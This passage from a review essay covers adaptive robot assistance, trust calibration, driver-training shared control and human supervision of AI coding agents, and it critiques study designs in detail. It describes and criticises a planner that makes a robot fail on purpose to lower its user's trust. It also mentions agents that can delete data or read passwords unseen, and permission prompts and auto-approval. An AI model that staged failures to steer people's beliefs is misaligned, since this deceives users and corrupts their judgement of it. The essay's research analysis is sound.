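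This is a reasonable argument for giving beginners more help. However, the study had only four beginners, and the experts may have had too few collisions for help to reduce them much. Milliken and Hollinger also did not compare the program's choices with a fixed level of help, so the study does not show that adapting the level was better. Even the lowest level slowed the robot when an obstacle was straight ahead, so nobody drove entirely without help.

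Milliken and Hollinger's earlier pilot study, published in 2016 under the same title, shows how such an estimate can go wrong. One of its three drivers had used the simulator extensively and always finished fastest, but the program rated this driver a beginner for about the same share of the time as the other two. The program counted only collisions, so it may have mistaken an expert's fast, risky driving for a lack of skill.

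A single score also can't show which kind of help a person needs. *Skill-based human-robot cooperation in tele-operated path tracking* (Enayati, Ferrigno and de Momi, 2018) therefore assesses four aspects of the task separately. Seven novices traced a path with a remotely controlled robot arm once a day for seven days. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish first-day attempts from last-day attempts, using measures such as tracking error, top speed and how often people reached the limits of the hand controller. For a new user, the classifiers estimate the probability that the person is skilled at each aspect, and each estimate controls a different form of help. For example, the greatest guiding force is (1 − probability) × 3 newtons, so someone with a 70% chance of being skilled feels at most 0.9 newtons.

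Enayati and colleagues estimated skill from three attempts without help, so that success with help would not be mistaken for skill. Their overall classifier correctly distinguished novices from practised users in 34 of 36 cases. Six novices then received tailored help, and their median error on the first path fell from 2.5 mm to 1.2 mm, about the same as practised users' error. Six others who continued without help did not improve significantly.

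But no group received full help regardless of skill, and the researchers acknowledge that helping everyone fully might have worked as well or better. They argue for tailoring on the grounds that skilled users, such as surgeons, dislike forces that restrict their movements. They also didn't switch the help off again to see whether the novices had learned anything.

Another option is to let people choose how much help they get. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 participants controlled a robot arm with a joystick and set the amount of help with a dial. More help reduced their sense of being in control, unlike in the earlier dot-steering experiment, where participants did not notice the help. The setting people choose shows how much help they want, which may differ from how much they need. Someone who trusts the robot too much might turn the help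 up where it is least reliable.

### Estimating trust from interventions

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP in which the hidden state is the user's trust. A person and a robot arm clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scores points as follows:

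| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Letting the robot take the glass gains points on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 9). Letting it take a bottle cannot lose points. A person who steps in to save the glass therefore shows some distrust, but letting the robot take a bottle reveals very little about the person's trust.

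To learn how trust changes, the researchers used data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7 after each object. In the model, a person's next level of trust depends on their current level and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in.

With this model, the robot moved the bottles first, when even distrustful people had no reason to stop it, and took the glass once its estimate of their trust was high enough. A simpler robot that maximized immediate reward began with the glass, and people with little trust stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 using a real robot, participants stepped in significantly less often with the trust-aware robot. Fewer interventions meant better teamwork in these experiments because the robot always succeeded, but with a robot that sometimes failed, they could equally have led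 to more broken glasses.

If the robot is likely to drop the glass, the same planning method can lead it to lower the person's trust. If the robot succeeds with the glass half the time, letting it try scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9, or −3 points on average, while stepping in scores 0. Deliberately failing to pick up a bottle loses 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it increases the probability that the person will step in when the robot reaches for the glass by more than 1/3. Chen and colleagues found that their planner sometimes made the robot fail on purpose, although nobody had programmed it specifically to do so.

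A machine that can communicate can correct trust more directly. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect for potholes with a simulated drone. The reliability of its automatic inspection could change with the weather. The software monitored when people relied on the automatic inspection and prompted them to reconsider if their choice looked wrong.

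Suppose a person finds 75% of potholes by hand, and the drone finds 90% in clear weather but only 50% in fog. Leaving the drone in charge in fog suggests too much trust, because the person is acting as if it could beat 75%. Insisting on inspecting by hand in clear weather suggests too little trust, because the person is acting as if it could not.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes a framework of this kind and reports that prompts given at such moments improved both trust and team performance. It adds that designers might avoid showing reliability information all the time because monitoring it adds to the user's workload. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Okamura and Yamada found that prompts in words worked better than visual signs or sounds.

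These prompts depend on the machine estimating its own reliability well. Fog is easy to detect, but a car that fails to detect a rubbish bag in the road cannot warn its driver about hitting it. The software also observes reliance rather than trust, so it may warn a tired person who relies on the drone despite already doubting it.

### The ethical objection to managing trust

The obvious objection to a robot that fails on purpose is that it deceives its user. When the robot fails to pick up the bottle, which it could have done, the person takes the failure as evidence of what it can do. Their trust may end up closer to the right level for the glass, but their mental model of the robot becomes less accurate, because they now believe it has trouble with bottles.

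*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common view in automation research that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The planner's staged failures arguably meet this condition, because the robot fails on purpose only when it is unreliable with the glass. But the user cannot see that connection, and would draw the same conclusion from a failure staged for another purpose.

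Moving the bottles first is easier to defend because the successes are real. Still, the planner chooses the order partly for its effect on the person, and success with plastic bottles is weak evidence that the robot can carry a wine glass. In Chen's experiments the robot could carry the glass, but a company that rewarded its robot for avoiding interruptions could use the same method to discourage people from stepping in when they should.

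Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. This may stop being true after long use, and people who learn that some failures are deliberate have a reason to dismiss the real ones too.

Airports also mislead screeners with planted images, but screeners know this happens and learn the truth after each test. A robot could likewise explain afterwards that it had failed on purpose. It would be simpler for the robot to warn the user beforehand that it often drops glasses. Chen's robot arm could not speak, so its planner had to use failures as a signal.

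The best argument for staged failures is that people may ignore a warning. Some drivers in Victor's study hit an obstacle despite half an hour of training about the car's limits, and seeing a machine fail may persuade people more than hearing that it can. But a designer could provide that experience openly, in a training session where the robot attempts things it does badly and the user knows why.

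### Updates that break a mental model

A user's mental model can also become wrong because the machine improves. Bansal and colleagues examined this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Suppose a person has learned that a system is always right about routine cases and usually wrong about unusual ones. They accept its answers on the routine cases and decide the unusual ones themselves, getting 27 of 30 right. Then the developer installs a more accurate version:

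| | Old system correct | New system correct | Team correct before update | Team correct after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 routine cases | 70 | 63 | 70 | 63 |
| 30 unusual cases | 10 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 97 | 90 |

The system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the team's accuracy falls from 97% to 90% because the person still accepts every answer on the routine cases.

These figures are invented, but Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that improves an AI system's accuracy can make the team perform worse. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In the example, if the new system keeps all 10 correct answers on unusual cases, its compatibility is 73 out of 80, or 91%. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed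 penalising new errors during training, which can lose some accuracy but preserves what users have learned about the system.

A robot creates a similar problem each time it adjusts its help. In Milliken and Hollinger's pilot trials, drivers who could not see which level of help was active often did not realise that it had changed. They drove as if the robot would behave as before, made mistakes and became frustrated. The researchers solved this by showing the current level on the screen. This is harder when the robot learns continuously, because its behaviour may change in ways that no label describes.

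### Robots that learn the user's tasks

Some robots adapt to what their user wants to do rather than to how well the user does it. A person who controls a robot arm from a wheelchair, for example, may open the same fridge every day. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) presents a robot that learns such tasks from repetition. It compares the user's current joystick movements with past ones. If they are similar, the robot imitates what the user did before and takes a larger share of control; otherwise, it returns control to the user.

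In a study with ten people, a robot using the new method helped with familiar goals about as well as one using an earlier method that needed a list of goals in advance. The earlier method could not help with a task missing from its list. When a user tried to open a drawer, it kept pulling the arm towards a nearby notepad. After six repetitions with the new method, users needed the joystick for significantly less of the drawer task. In a second study, nine of ten people preferred the new method to the alternatives.

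Jonnavittula and colleagues measured effort by how long people used the joystick, so less input counted as better help. This measure suits a disabled person who wants the robot to open the fridge. But someone who had stopped supervising the robot would also use the joystick less, and the measure would not distinguish them from a satisfied user.

The researchers acknowledge that their method does not account for confident users, who may stop giving input and rely on the robot entirely. The robot needs the user's commands to recognise the task, and it learns by imitating them, so a session with no commands could teach it to do nothing. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes an earlier version in which the robot inferred the task only from the person's actions, so that it would not treat its own movements as evidence of what the person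 wanted. The later paper suggests storing only sessions in which the user makes corrections. That would keep empty sessions out of the data, but the robot still could not tell whether a movement went uncorrected because it was right or because nobody was watching.

*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, a system designed to improve at a task it already knows. If the user's command differs too much from the robot's planned movement, the robot pauses briefly. If the user persists, the robot follows the command. After the attempt, it learns a straight line from where the mistaken movement began to where the user's correction ended. It doesn't copy the whole path because that would include its own mistake and the user's recovery from it.

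To separate the robot's learning from the user's, Tao and colleagues had ten people use ILSA and ten others use a version that never learned. Both groups also controlled the arm entirely by hand. The tasks included a shelf and a drawer that the robot had not learned to avoid. With ILSA, the average time fell from 92.1 seconds to 47.9 for pouring cereal and from 82.0 seconds to 52.7 for putting away a pill bottle. By the fourth attempt, the ILSA group was significantly faster than the group using the fixed version, but the two groups did not differ significantly when controlling the arm by hand.

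This is better evidence for adaptation than most of the skill and trust studies provide, because it includes a fixed version of the same system. But ILSA adapted to correct for the robot's missing information about the shelf and the drawer, not to suit differences in the users' skill. Tao and colleagues varied the order of the two methods, so some people controlled the arm by hand before using ILSA and others after. Comparing the two groups' manual times would give a first indication of whether ILSA helped or hindered manual skill, but the paper does not report this comparison, and the groups would be very small.

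Users also change their behaviour to suit the robot. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which the robot plans for this by estimating how willing a person is to adopt its way of doing a task. If the person seems willing to switch, the robot can persist with a better method. Otherwise it can follow the person's preference, which helps preserve trust. The team performed better when both sides adapted than when only one did. A robot that only follows its user may repeat a poor method indefinitely, but a robot that persists needs to be right about which method is better.

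### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent shared-autonomy methods often estimate the user's goal rather than their skill. Farhadi and colleagues' method keeps a probability for each possible goal, gives less help when the goal is unclear, and gives more when obstacles leave little room for error. Its success rate was 6.3% higher than existing methods'. The calculation includes a number for how closely a person's commands follow the best route, which is close to a measure of skill, but the robot updates only its estimate of the goal as it observes the user. It could therefore mistake an unskilled user's unsteady commands for a change of goal.

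Robots are also becoming less dependent on preset lists of tasks. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 participants worked with a robot arm that had to infer their goals during the work. The robot started some tasks with no relevant skills, so the user guided it through the whole task the first time. It then built and corrected its skills over later attempts.

Some research still addresses skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines how expertise affects when people intervene in simulated robot missions, to inform adaptive designs. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses shared control to estimate which parts of a task a learner is most ready to practise.

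Research on trust has moved from raising trust to matching it to what a system can do, as *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) recommends, but the match is still difficult to measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers usually test it by changing how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on the system, which treats reliance and trust as nearly the same. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) distinguishes the two, but its researchers had no data on how well the AI systems performed. They asked people whether their own trust was at the right level, and someone who trusted a system too much would probably say yes.

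*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, covers 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and sorts them by their main benefit to the user. In 111 papers, the aim was to improve the quality of the user's input, for example by correcting an imprecise joystick movement. In the rest, it was to save the user time, reduce the input needed, or let one person direct several robots. None of the categories was for making the user more skilled.

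Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means the researchers ran no proper user study. The others had a median of 10 participants. Most experiments in the review lasted less than an hour, which is enough time to show that help works but not whether months of it lead to over-trust or lost skill.

Hagenow and colleagues also point out that people may change what they do to suit the robot. If it makes good coffee and terrible tea, an owner who prefers tea may settle for coffee. The robot would then record more successes and fewer corrections, even though it had not improved.

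## Driving assistance designed to teach

A few researchers have designed shared control to make its users more skilled. They want the machine to help drivers without making them worse at driving once the help stops. Most of their experiments use driving simulators, where learners can crash safely and be tested without help in a few minutes.

### Guidance through the steering wheel

Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, treats assistance and training as two ways of adjusting the difficulty of a task. Assistance makes driving easier to reduce the driver's workload. A trainer also makes a task easier if it is too hard for the learner, but keeps it hard enough to require effort. Wada looks for a level of difficulty between the two, where the driver works less hard than without help but still improves. Designers currently find this level mostly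 by trial and error.

Some rehabilitation robots exaggerate a patient's errors by pushing the limb further off course, which can help patients who are already fairly skilled. Wada rules this out for cars because therapy is separate from daily life, whereas people use driver assistance on real journeys and would not accept a system that made driving harder.

Wada's example is a system that helps people reverse into a parking space. The driver steers, and a motor adds a turning force to the wheel:

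torque = −gain × distance from path × (steering angle − desired angle)

Because the two errors are multiplied, the guidance weakens as the car gets closer to the path. With a gain of 1 and the wheel 20 degrees from the desired angle, the torque is 8 units when the car is 0.4 metres off the path, 2 units when it is 0.1 metres off, and zero when it is exactly on the path.

Eighteen people who drove less than once a month tried this in a simulator. They parked ten times alone, ten times in a help phase, and six more times alone. During the help phase, the gain was 1 for six of them, 0.5 for another six, and 0 for the last six, who therefore received no help.

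Both groups that received help followed the ideal path more closely during the help and in the first three attempts after it than they had before. In the last three attempts, when drivers again had to choose where to start reversing, as they had at the beginning, only the group with the strongest help was still significantly better than before the help. The errors of the group without help did not change significantly (p = 0.057).

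More help seems to have produced more learning here, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. The guidance may have shown these inexperienced drivers when to turn the wheel, much as the guided joystick helped children learn when to start a turn in a wheelchair.

Drivers whose errors fell most while they had help also tended to show the largest reductions afterwards (a correlation of 0.73). Wada takes this as a sign that performing better with help leads to more learning. But both reductions are measured from the same starting score, so anyone who parked unusually badly at first would show a large reduction both times. Even if the scores before, during and after the help were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be about 0.5.

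The parking space and the surrounding cars were also the same in every attempt, so people may have memorised one sequence of steering movements. The experimenters had told them to follow the wheel and not resist it, which drivers might not do on the road.

### Leaving small mistakes alone

A machine can also leave room for learning by ignoring minor errors. Bragg and Brunskill proposed a rule for this in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020). They use the term "learning-compatible performance support" for help that also promotes learning or maintains skill.

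The program decides whether to override the user by comparing the Q-value of the user's action with that of the best possible action. An action's Q-value is the total reward expected from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The program can override the user only if the gap between the two values exceeds a threshold, and the chance that it does so is proportional to the gap (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *Proximal State Nudging*).

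Suppose the program can override the user only when the best action is worth at least 20 points more than the user's choice, and the chance of an override is 0.5% per point of that gap. If the best action is worth 180 and the user chooses one worth 175, the gap is 5 and the user's choice stands. If the user chooses one worth 60, the gap is 120 and the program overrides it 60% of the time. The user experiences the results of every small mistake and some of the large ones. With ordinary blending, the machine corrects part of every action, whether the mistake matters or not.

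Bragg and Brunskill report that the method greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight control task, while still giving a lot of support. For everyday driving, the values are hard to know. Srivastava and colleagues did not test the rule on human drivers, because it is hard to train an expert program for tasks as complex as racing and parking.

If the machine usually corrects a learner's large mistakes, the learner also gets little practice at recovering from them, which a driver may need to do when taking over from failing automation. The rule responds to how serious the consequences of a mistake are, which is a poor guide to whether the learner is ready to correct it.

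### The zone of proximal development

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described what a learner is ready for as the zone of proximal development, the gap between what a person can do alone and what they can do with help. A driver who gets round a bend only when an instructor helps with the brake is in this zone for that bend. A driver who takes it easily alone has moved past the zone, and one who spins off even with help has not reached it.

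*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* scores each skill by how much the machine's help improves the learner's driving. The learner drives with and without help, and software compares the two performances on each stretch of track. It weights each difference by how much that stretch involves the skill, then adds the results. Suppose help improves a driver's performance by 10 points on a bend that is 80% braking and 20% throttle, and by 2 points on a straight that is 10% braking and 90% throttle. Braking scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2 and throttle scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so this driver should practise braking first.

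The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a two-mile racetrack in California, with 50 people who had never driven on a racetrack. They first checked the scores against the judgment of a professional racing coach, who watched videos of 20 participants and decided in what order each should work on steering, braking and throttle. For the ten who had driven with strong help, in which the car supplied 80% of the control, the scores agreed with the coach more than 90% of the time. Agreement was lower for the ten with weak help, in which the car supplied 5%. It also fell when the researchers calculated the scores without including performance with help.

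This is useful evidence that the difference between a person's driving with and without help can identify what they should practise. However, the coach put braking first for only two participants, so the software mostly had to choose between steering and throttle.

The other 30 participants drove with strong help and then practised for five minutes, some alone and some with coaching on the skill with their highest score. Those who were coached had full control of that part of the driving, such as the throttle, while the car supplied 80% of the rest. Everyone then drove three laps without help.

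| Average change from first laps | Practised alone | Coached |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 seconds faster | 29 seconds faster |
| Jerk (lower is smoother) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Share of laps finished within three minutes | +7 points | +28 points |

The first three differences were significant. The coached drivers did not become more consistent than the others from one lap to the next.

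When tested without the machine, these drivers had learned more than people who practised alone for the same time. The experiment does not show that choosing the skill individually helped, because the coached drivers were also told which skill to work on and had the car's help with everything else. To test this, another group could have received the same coaching on a randomly chosen skill, or on throttle first for everyone. The coach's comments suggest that starting with throttle would have suited most of the drivers.

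Participants found the coaching significantly more challenging than the strong help but about equally helpful. One wrote that strong help made it hard to know how to improve. Another struggled while practising steering and didn't feel any better at it, but was convinced afterwards that their steering had improved. Drivers who could choose their help might therefore avoid the kind that teaches them most.

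### Steering people towards places where they can learn

In *Proximal State Nudging*, published in May 2026, most of the same researchers applied the idea from moment to moment. Their program estimates how much a driver could learn in each state (a combination of position, direction and speed). It guides the driver towards states that offer more to learn, while still trying to complete the task well.

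The estimate, called learnability, starts from a subtraction:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The program estimates both terms from recorded attempts, using one model for helped attempts and another for unhelped ones, and converts the difference between them to a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary S-shaped curve converts a difference of zero to 0.5, so designers have to shift the scale if they want places where help makes no difference to score close to 0.

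The program then compares several short paths the car could take and gives each a score:

plan score = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

The weights w₁ and w₂ were both 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose one path has a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.5, and another has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.8. The first scores 0.35 + 0.25, or 0.60, and the second scores 0.10 + 0.40, or 0.50. The program takes the first step of the higher-scoring path, which in this case teaches more even though the driving is worse, and then plans again.

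A more cautious designer could give learnability a weight of 0.2 and reward a weight of 0.8. The second path would then score 0.68 and the first 0.54. The choice between these two paths changes when the weight on learnability reaches 0.375. Such comparisons make sense only if learnability and reward are on similar scales, since a reward measured in hundreds of points would far outweigh a learnability of at most 1.

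The program also changes how much it helps:

help = base level × (1 − learnability)

With a base level of 0.8, the machine keeps a weight of 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3) where learnability is 0.7, and 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9) where learnability is 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues reduce help most where learnability is highest because people can connect results to their own actions only when the machine does little.

This rule withdraws help in the places where it had made the most difference to performance. That is reasonable for teaching, but it can be dangerous if the driver's mistakes there could cause serious harm. Unlike a patient's hand in a rehabilitation robot, a car that strays from its path may hit something.

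### A simulated lander

The researchers first tried the method on simulated students in Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The students were small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 300 attempts. An expert network, trained beforehand, helped them.

The base level of help was only 0.1. Higher levels made the students worse at landing alone and did not improve their landings with help. Every 30 attempts, the program tested the students with and without help and updated its learnability estimates. After 90 attempts, it rated the area straight below the spacecraft as too easy and the far right as too hard. The most learnable states were somewhat off-centre, where a student had something to correct but could still recover.

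By the end, students trained with nudging landed successfully without help significantly more often than those trained with any of the four alternatives: Bragg and Brunskill's rule, ordinary blending, a program that stays close to the user's input while maximising reward, and practice without help. While the help was on, the nudged students did about as well as those using Bragg and Brunskill's rule or the reward-maximising program, and they crashed much less than those who practised alone. The conference abstract of *Proximal State Nudging* reports a similar advantage over existing forms of shared autonomy in a second simulated environment.

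Practice with help can produce better unassisted landings than practice without it. Unhelped students learned slowly, and a student that keeps crashing in the same way spends little time in states where it could learn to land. The simulation shows that an assistant can fix this by changing which situations a learner meets. But human learners differ from these networks in many ways. They have years of experience, form theories about what went wrong, and can stop trying when a machine does the work.

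### Racing and parking with human drivers

Two further studies used a driving simulator. Each had 30 participants, mostly university students, split into three groups of ten. One group practised alone, one practised with ordinary blending, in which the car's input had a weight of 0.8, and one practised with nudging, in which the base level of help was also 0.8.

In the racing study, participants drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. The program used 50 earlier drives by novices, with and without help, to estimate how much there was to learn at each part of the track. The estimate was highest at a tight turn near the end of the lap. The program chose among routes based on five expert laps and gave shorter routes a higher reward.

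In the parking study, participants tried to reverse into a 13-metre gap between two vehicles. They made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, and then four more alone, two of them from an unfamiliar angle. The learnability estimates came from 272 attempts by 17 other novices. The program chose where to begin the final manoeuvre and guided the driver there.

| Measure | Nudging compared with blending | Nudging compared with practising alone |
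|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About five times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gains in smoothness and closeness to an expert's path | Larger, but not significantly | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly few | Less than half as many |
| Parking: gains in time and collisions | Larger, mainly from the unfamiliar angle | Larger, mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
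| Parking: collisions during practice | Significantly more | Less than 60% as many |

In Srivastava and colleagues' results, nudging reduced the trade-off between safe practice and learning but did not eliminate it, although they conclude that it did. The experimenters had asked everyone to improve their lap times, and people who practised alone improved theirs more. The researchers suggest that those drivers concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control, which may be true, but the drivers had followed their instructions. In the parking study, blending was the safest way to practise.

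The earlier racing study had the opposite result for lap time. Coached drivers improved by 18 seconds more than those who practised alone. They each had an individual assessment, a named skill to work on and five minutes to practise it, while the nudged drivers had two laps and no individual assessment. Any of these differences, or chance, might explain the contrasting results, but there is some reason to think that telling people what to practise has a benefit beyond steering them towards it.

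The paper's largest result, that nudging produced up to seven times the gain of blending, comes from parking from the unfamiliar angle. A ratio like this can exaggerate a modest difference. Nobody parked from that angle before the practice, so the researchers measured the gain against attempts from an easier or harder position. Suppose the unfamiliar angle adds 8 seconds to anyone's time, and practice makes one group 15 seconds faster and the other 9 seconds faster. The measured gains are then 7 seconds and 1 second, a ratio of seven, although the true ratio is less than two. The difference between the groups is 6 seconds either way, so it is the better figure to report.

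Blending is also a weak baseline for learning, because a driver who has only a fifth of the control for two of six laps gets less practice than anyone else. Nudging differs from blending both in the paths it chooses and in giving the driver more control wherever learnability is high. If the extra control explains the gain, a car that used a constant weight of 0.5 might teach just as well. A group with the same average amount of help as the nudged drivers, but no nudging, would have settled this.

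An experiment like this, with only ten people in each group, will usually miss differences smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The significant results are therefore probably at the high end of what the experiment could have shown, and a larger repeat may well show smaller effects.

### One estimate for everybody

In the simulation, the program updated its learnability estimates as each student improved. In the human studies, the researchers fixed the estimates beforehand using other people's driving, assuming that learnability would not change much within an hour.

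The racing program still responded to what a driver was doing. At the tight turn, it would guide a slow driver to take the bend wide and a fast driver to work on the stretch just after its midpoint. But it gave the same estimate for two drivers who reached the same place at the same speed, even if one had mastered the turn and the other had been lucky.

The parking program adapted even less. It treated the reward as constant, so only learnability could affect its choice, and its estimates of learnability favoured starting directly in front of the space. An instructor who told every learner to start there might achieve the same result without the software. These experiments are better evidence for a well-chosen fixed lesson than for adapting lessons to the individual.

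### Whose skill does the gap measure?

A more basic problem is that a large gap between the reward earned with help and without it may reflect only how good the machine is. Vygotsky had in mind a learner who solves a problem with some guidance. When the car has 80% of the control, it may get round a bend that is far beyond the driver's ability, and the driver may learn nothing.

Srivastava and colleagues expect states that are too hard to receive a low score, because the student will do badly there with or without help. This works if the help is weak, as in Lunar Lander, where help with a weight of 0.1 could not prevent every failure. It is much less likely to work with a weight of 0.8.

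Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a different score, developed for choosing which tasks a computer program should train on:

score = learner's chance of success × (best possible chance − learner's chance)

The first factor is zero for a task the learner never manages, and the second is zero for a task the learner already does as well as anyone could. The two scores can lead to very different lessons. Suppose an ideal driver would get round three bends every time:

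| Bend | Learner alone | Learner with help | Gap | Score from Tzannetos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 95% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Hairpin | 0% | 85% | 0.85 | 0 |

The gap is largest on the hairpin, where the learner always fails without help, while the other score is highest on the medium bend. If the program used the gap directly as its measure of learnability, it would also cut the help on the hairpin from 0.8 to 0.12, leaving the learner almost unaided on the one bend they cannot manage alone.

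Tzannetos and colleagues proved that their rule picks the task with the greatest expected improvement for a simple simulated learner, which gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and learns nothing from failure. People can learn from failing, because they see whether they braked too late or turned too early. The score also leaves out help, so it would never choose a task that someone can do only with support. Vygotsky thought teaching was most useful for such tasks. For example, a stroke patient who cannot lift an arm alone may still benefit from practising with a robot.

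The racing coach's judgements offer some support for using the gap. Scores based on strong help matched those judgements better than scores based on weak help, although strong help should have made the problem worse. But the scores compared only three broad skills, and a coach's opinion about what to practise does not measure learning. A better test of the two formulas would be to assign novices at random to practise different bends, test them afterwards without help, and see which score better predicted their improvement. The nudging studies compared whole training methods, so they do not show which formula is better.

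### From learning a skill to keeping one

The full title of the nudging paper says the method reduces skill atrophy, but its human studies measured how people acquire a skill. The participants were learners who took their tests within about an hour of starting. A driver who improves less with blending than with nudging has not lost any skill. The researchers did not retest participants a week later, when some of the gains might have faded. Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of retention.

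The help rule could behave badly with skilled users. An expert driver does about as well alone as with the machine, so learnability is close to zero almost everywhere and help stays near its base level of 0.8. The car would then do most of the driving for the person who needs it least. If the driver's skill declined, they would do worse alone than with the machine, and learnability would rise. At a learnability of 0.3, for example, help would fall to 0.56 and the driver would get more practice. The method would respond to atrophy only after it had begun, and only if it kept checking how well the driver did alone instead of relying on estimates fixed beforehand.

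A designer could avoid this by treating a mastered skill differently from one that is out of reach, although both can produce a small gap. Once the driver has mastered a skill, the program could still return control at intervals, much as Bainbridge recommended a period of manual work in every shift.

The method also poses a problem on public roads, where passengers and other drivers would share the risk if a car chose a more instructive path over a safer one. Unlike people in a simulator, they may not have agreed to a lesson. A carmaker could rule out any path below a set standard of safety before comparing how learnable the remaining paths are, which is stricter than giving safety a large weight.

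A study of atrophy would need to test people who already drive well, without help, before they use the system for months. One group would get nudging based on changing estimates of each driver, and another would get nudging based on fixed estimates. A third would get ordinary blending with the same average amount of help, and a fourth would drive by hand at set times. People who continued to drive entirely by hand would show how much scores change without automation. The final tests should include both an unexpected failure and ordinary driving after drivers are told the help is off, and the researchers should repeat these tests some weeks later.

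Such a study would need far more than ten people in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 64 in each. The tests could also affect the results, because driving without help is practice. An adaptive system has to switch its help off regularly to estimate learnability, and those drives might preserve a driver's skill even if the nudging did nothing. The comparison groups would therefore need the same number of drives without help, and some drivers should be tested only at the beginning and the end.

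## Programmers supervising AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software for its user. A language model chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out by reading or editing files or running commands on the user's computer. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the shop's code for the payment routine, reads it and runs the tests. The model receives the results and chooses the next step, perhaps an edit, and then another test. This continues until the agent reports that it has finished or asks a question, or until the programmer interrupts it.

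Programmers can review an agent's code as they have long reviewed one another's, but the code does not record everything the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file of passwords, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Permission prompts let the programmer check such actions beforehand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user to approve every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The prompt shows the command, but to judge it well, the user has to know what it does and whether the task calls for it. A prompt to delete a folder of temporary files may look almost the same as a prompt to delete a folder that holds the only record of customers' orders.

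The user can also let the agent run without asking, or write rules that approve certain commands in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeatedly approving steps and relying on an automated check they could not inspect. Permission given in advance may also be wrong for a later situation.

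### What agents could do by late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

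In an earlier set of OpenAI figures, covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher who trusted the agent equally with both would be badly wrong about at least one. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific for situations like this. The jobs an agent usually fails at also keep changing, so someone who learned them in March would have needed to learn them again by October.

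### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people with different amounts of experience of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

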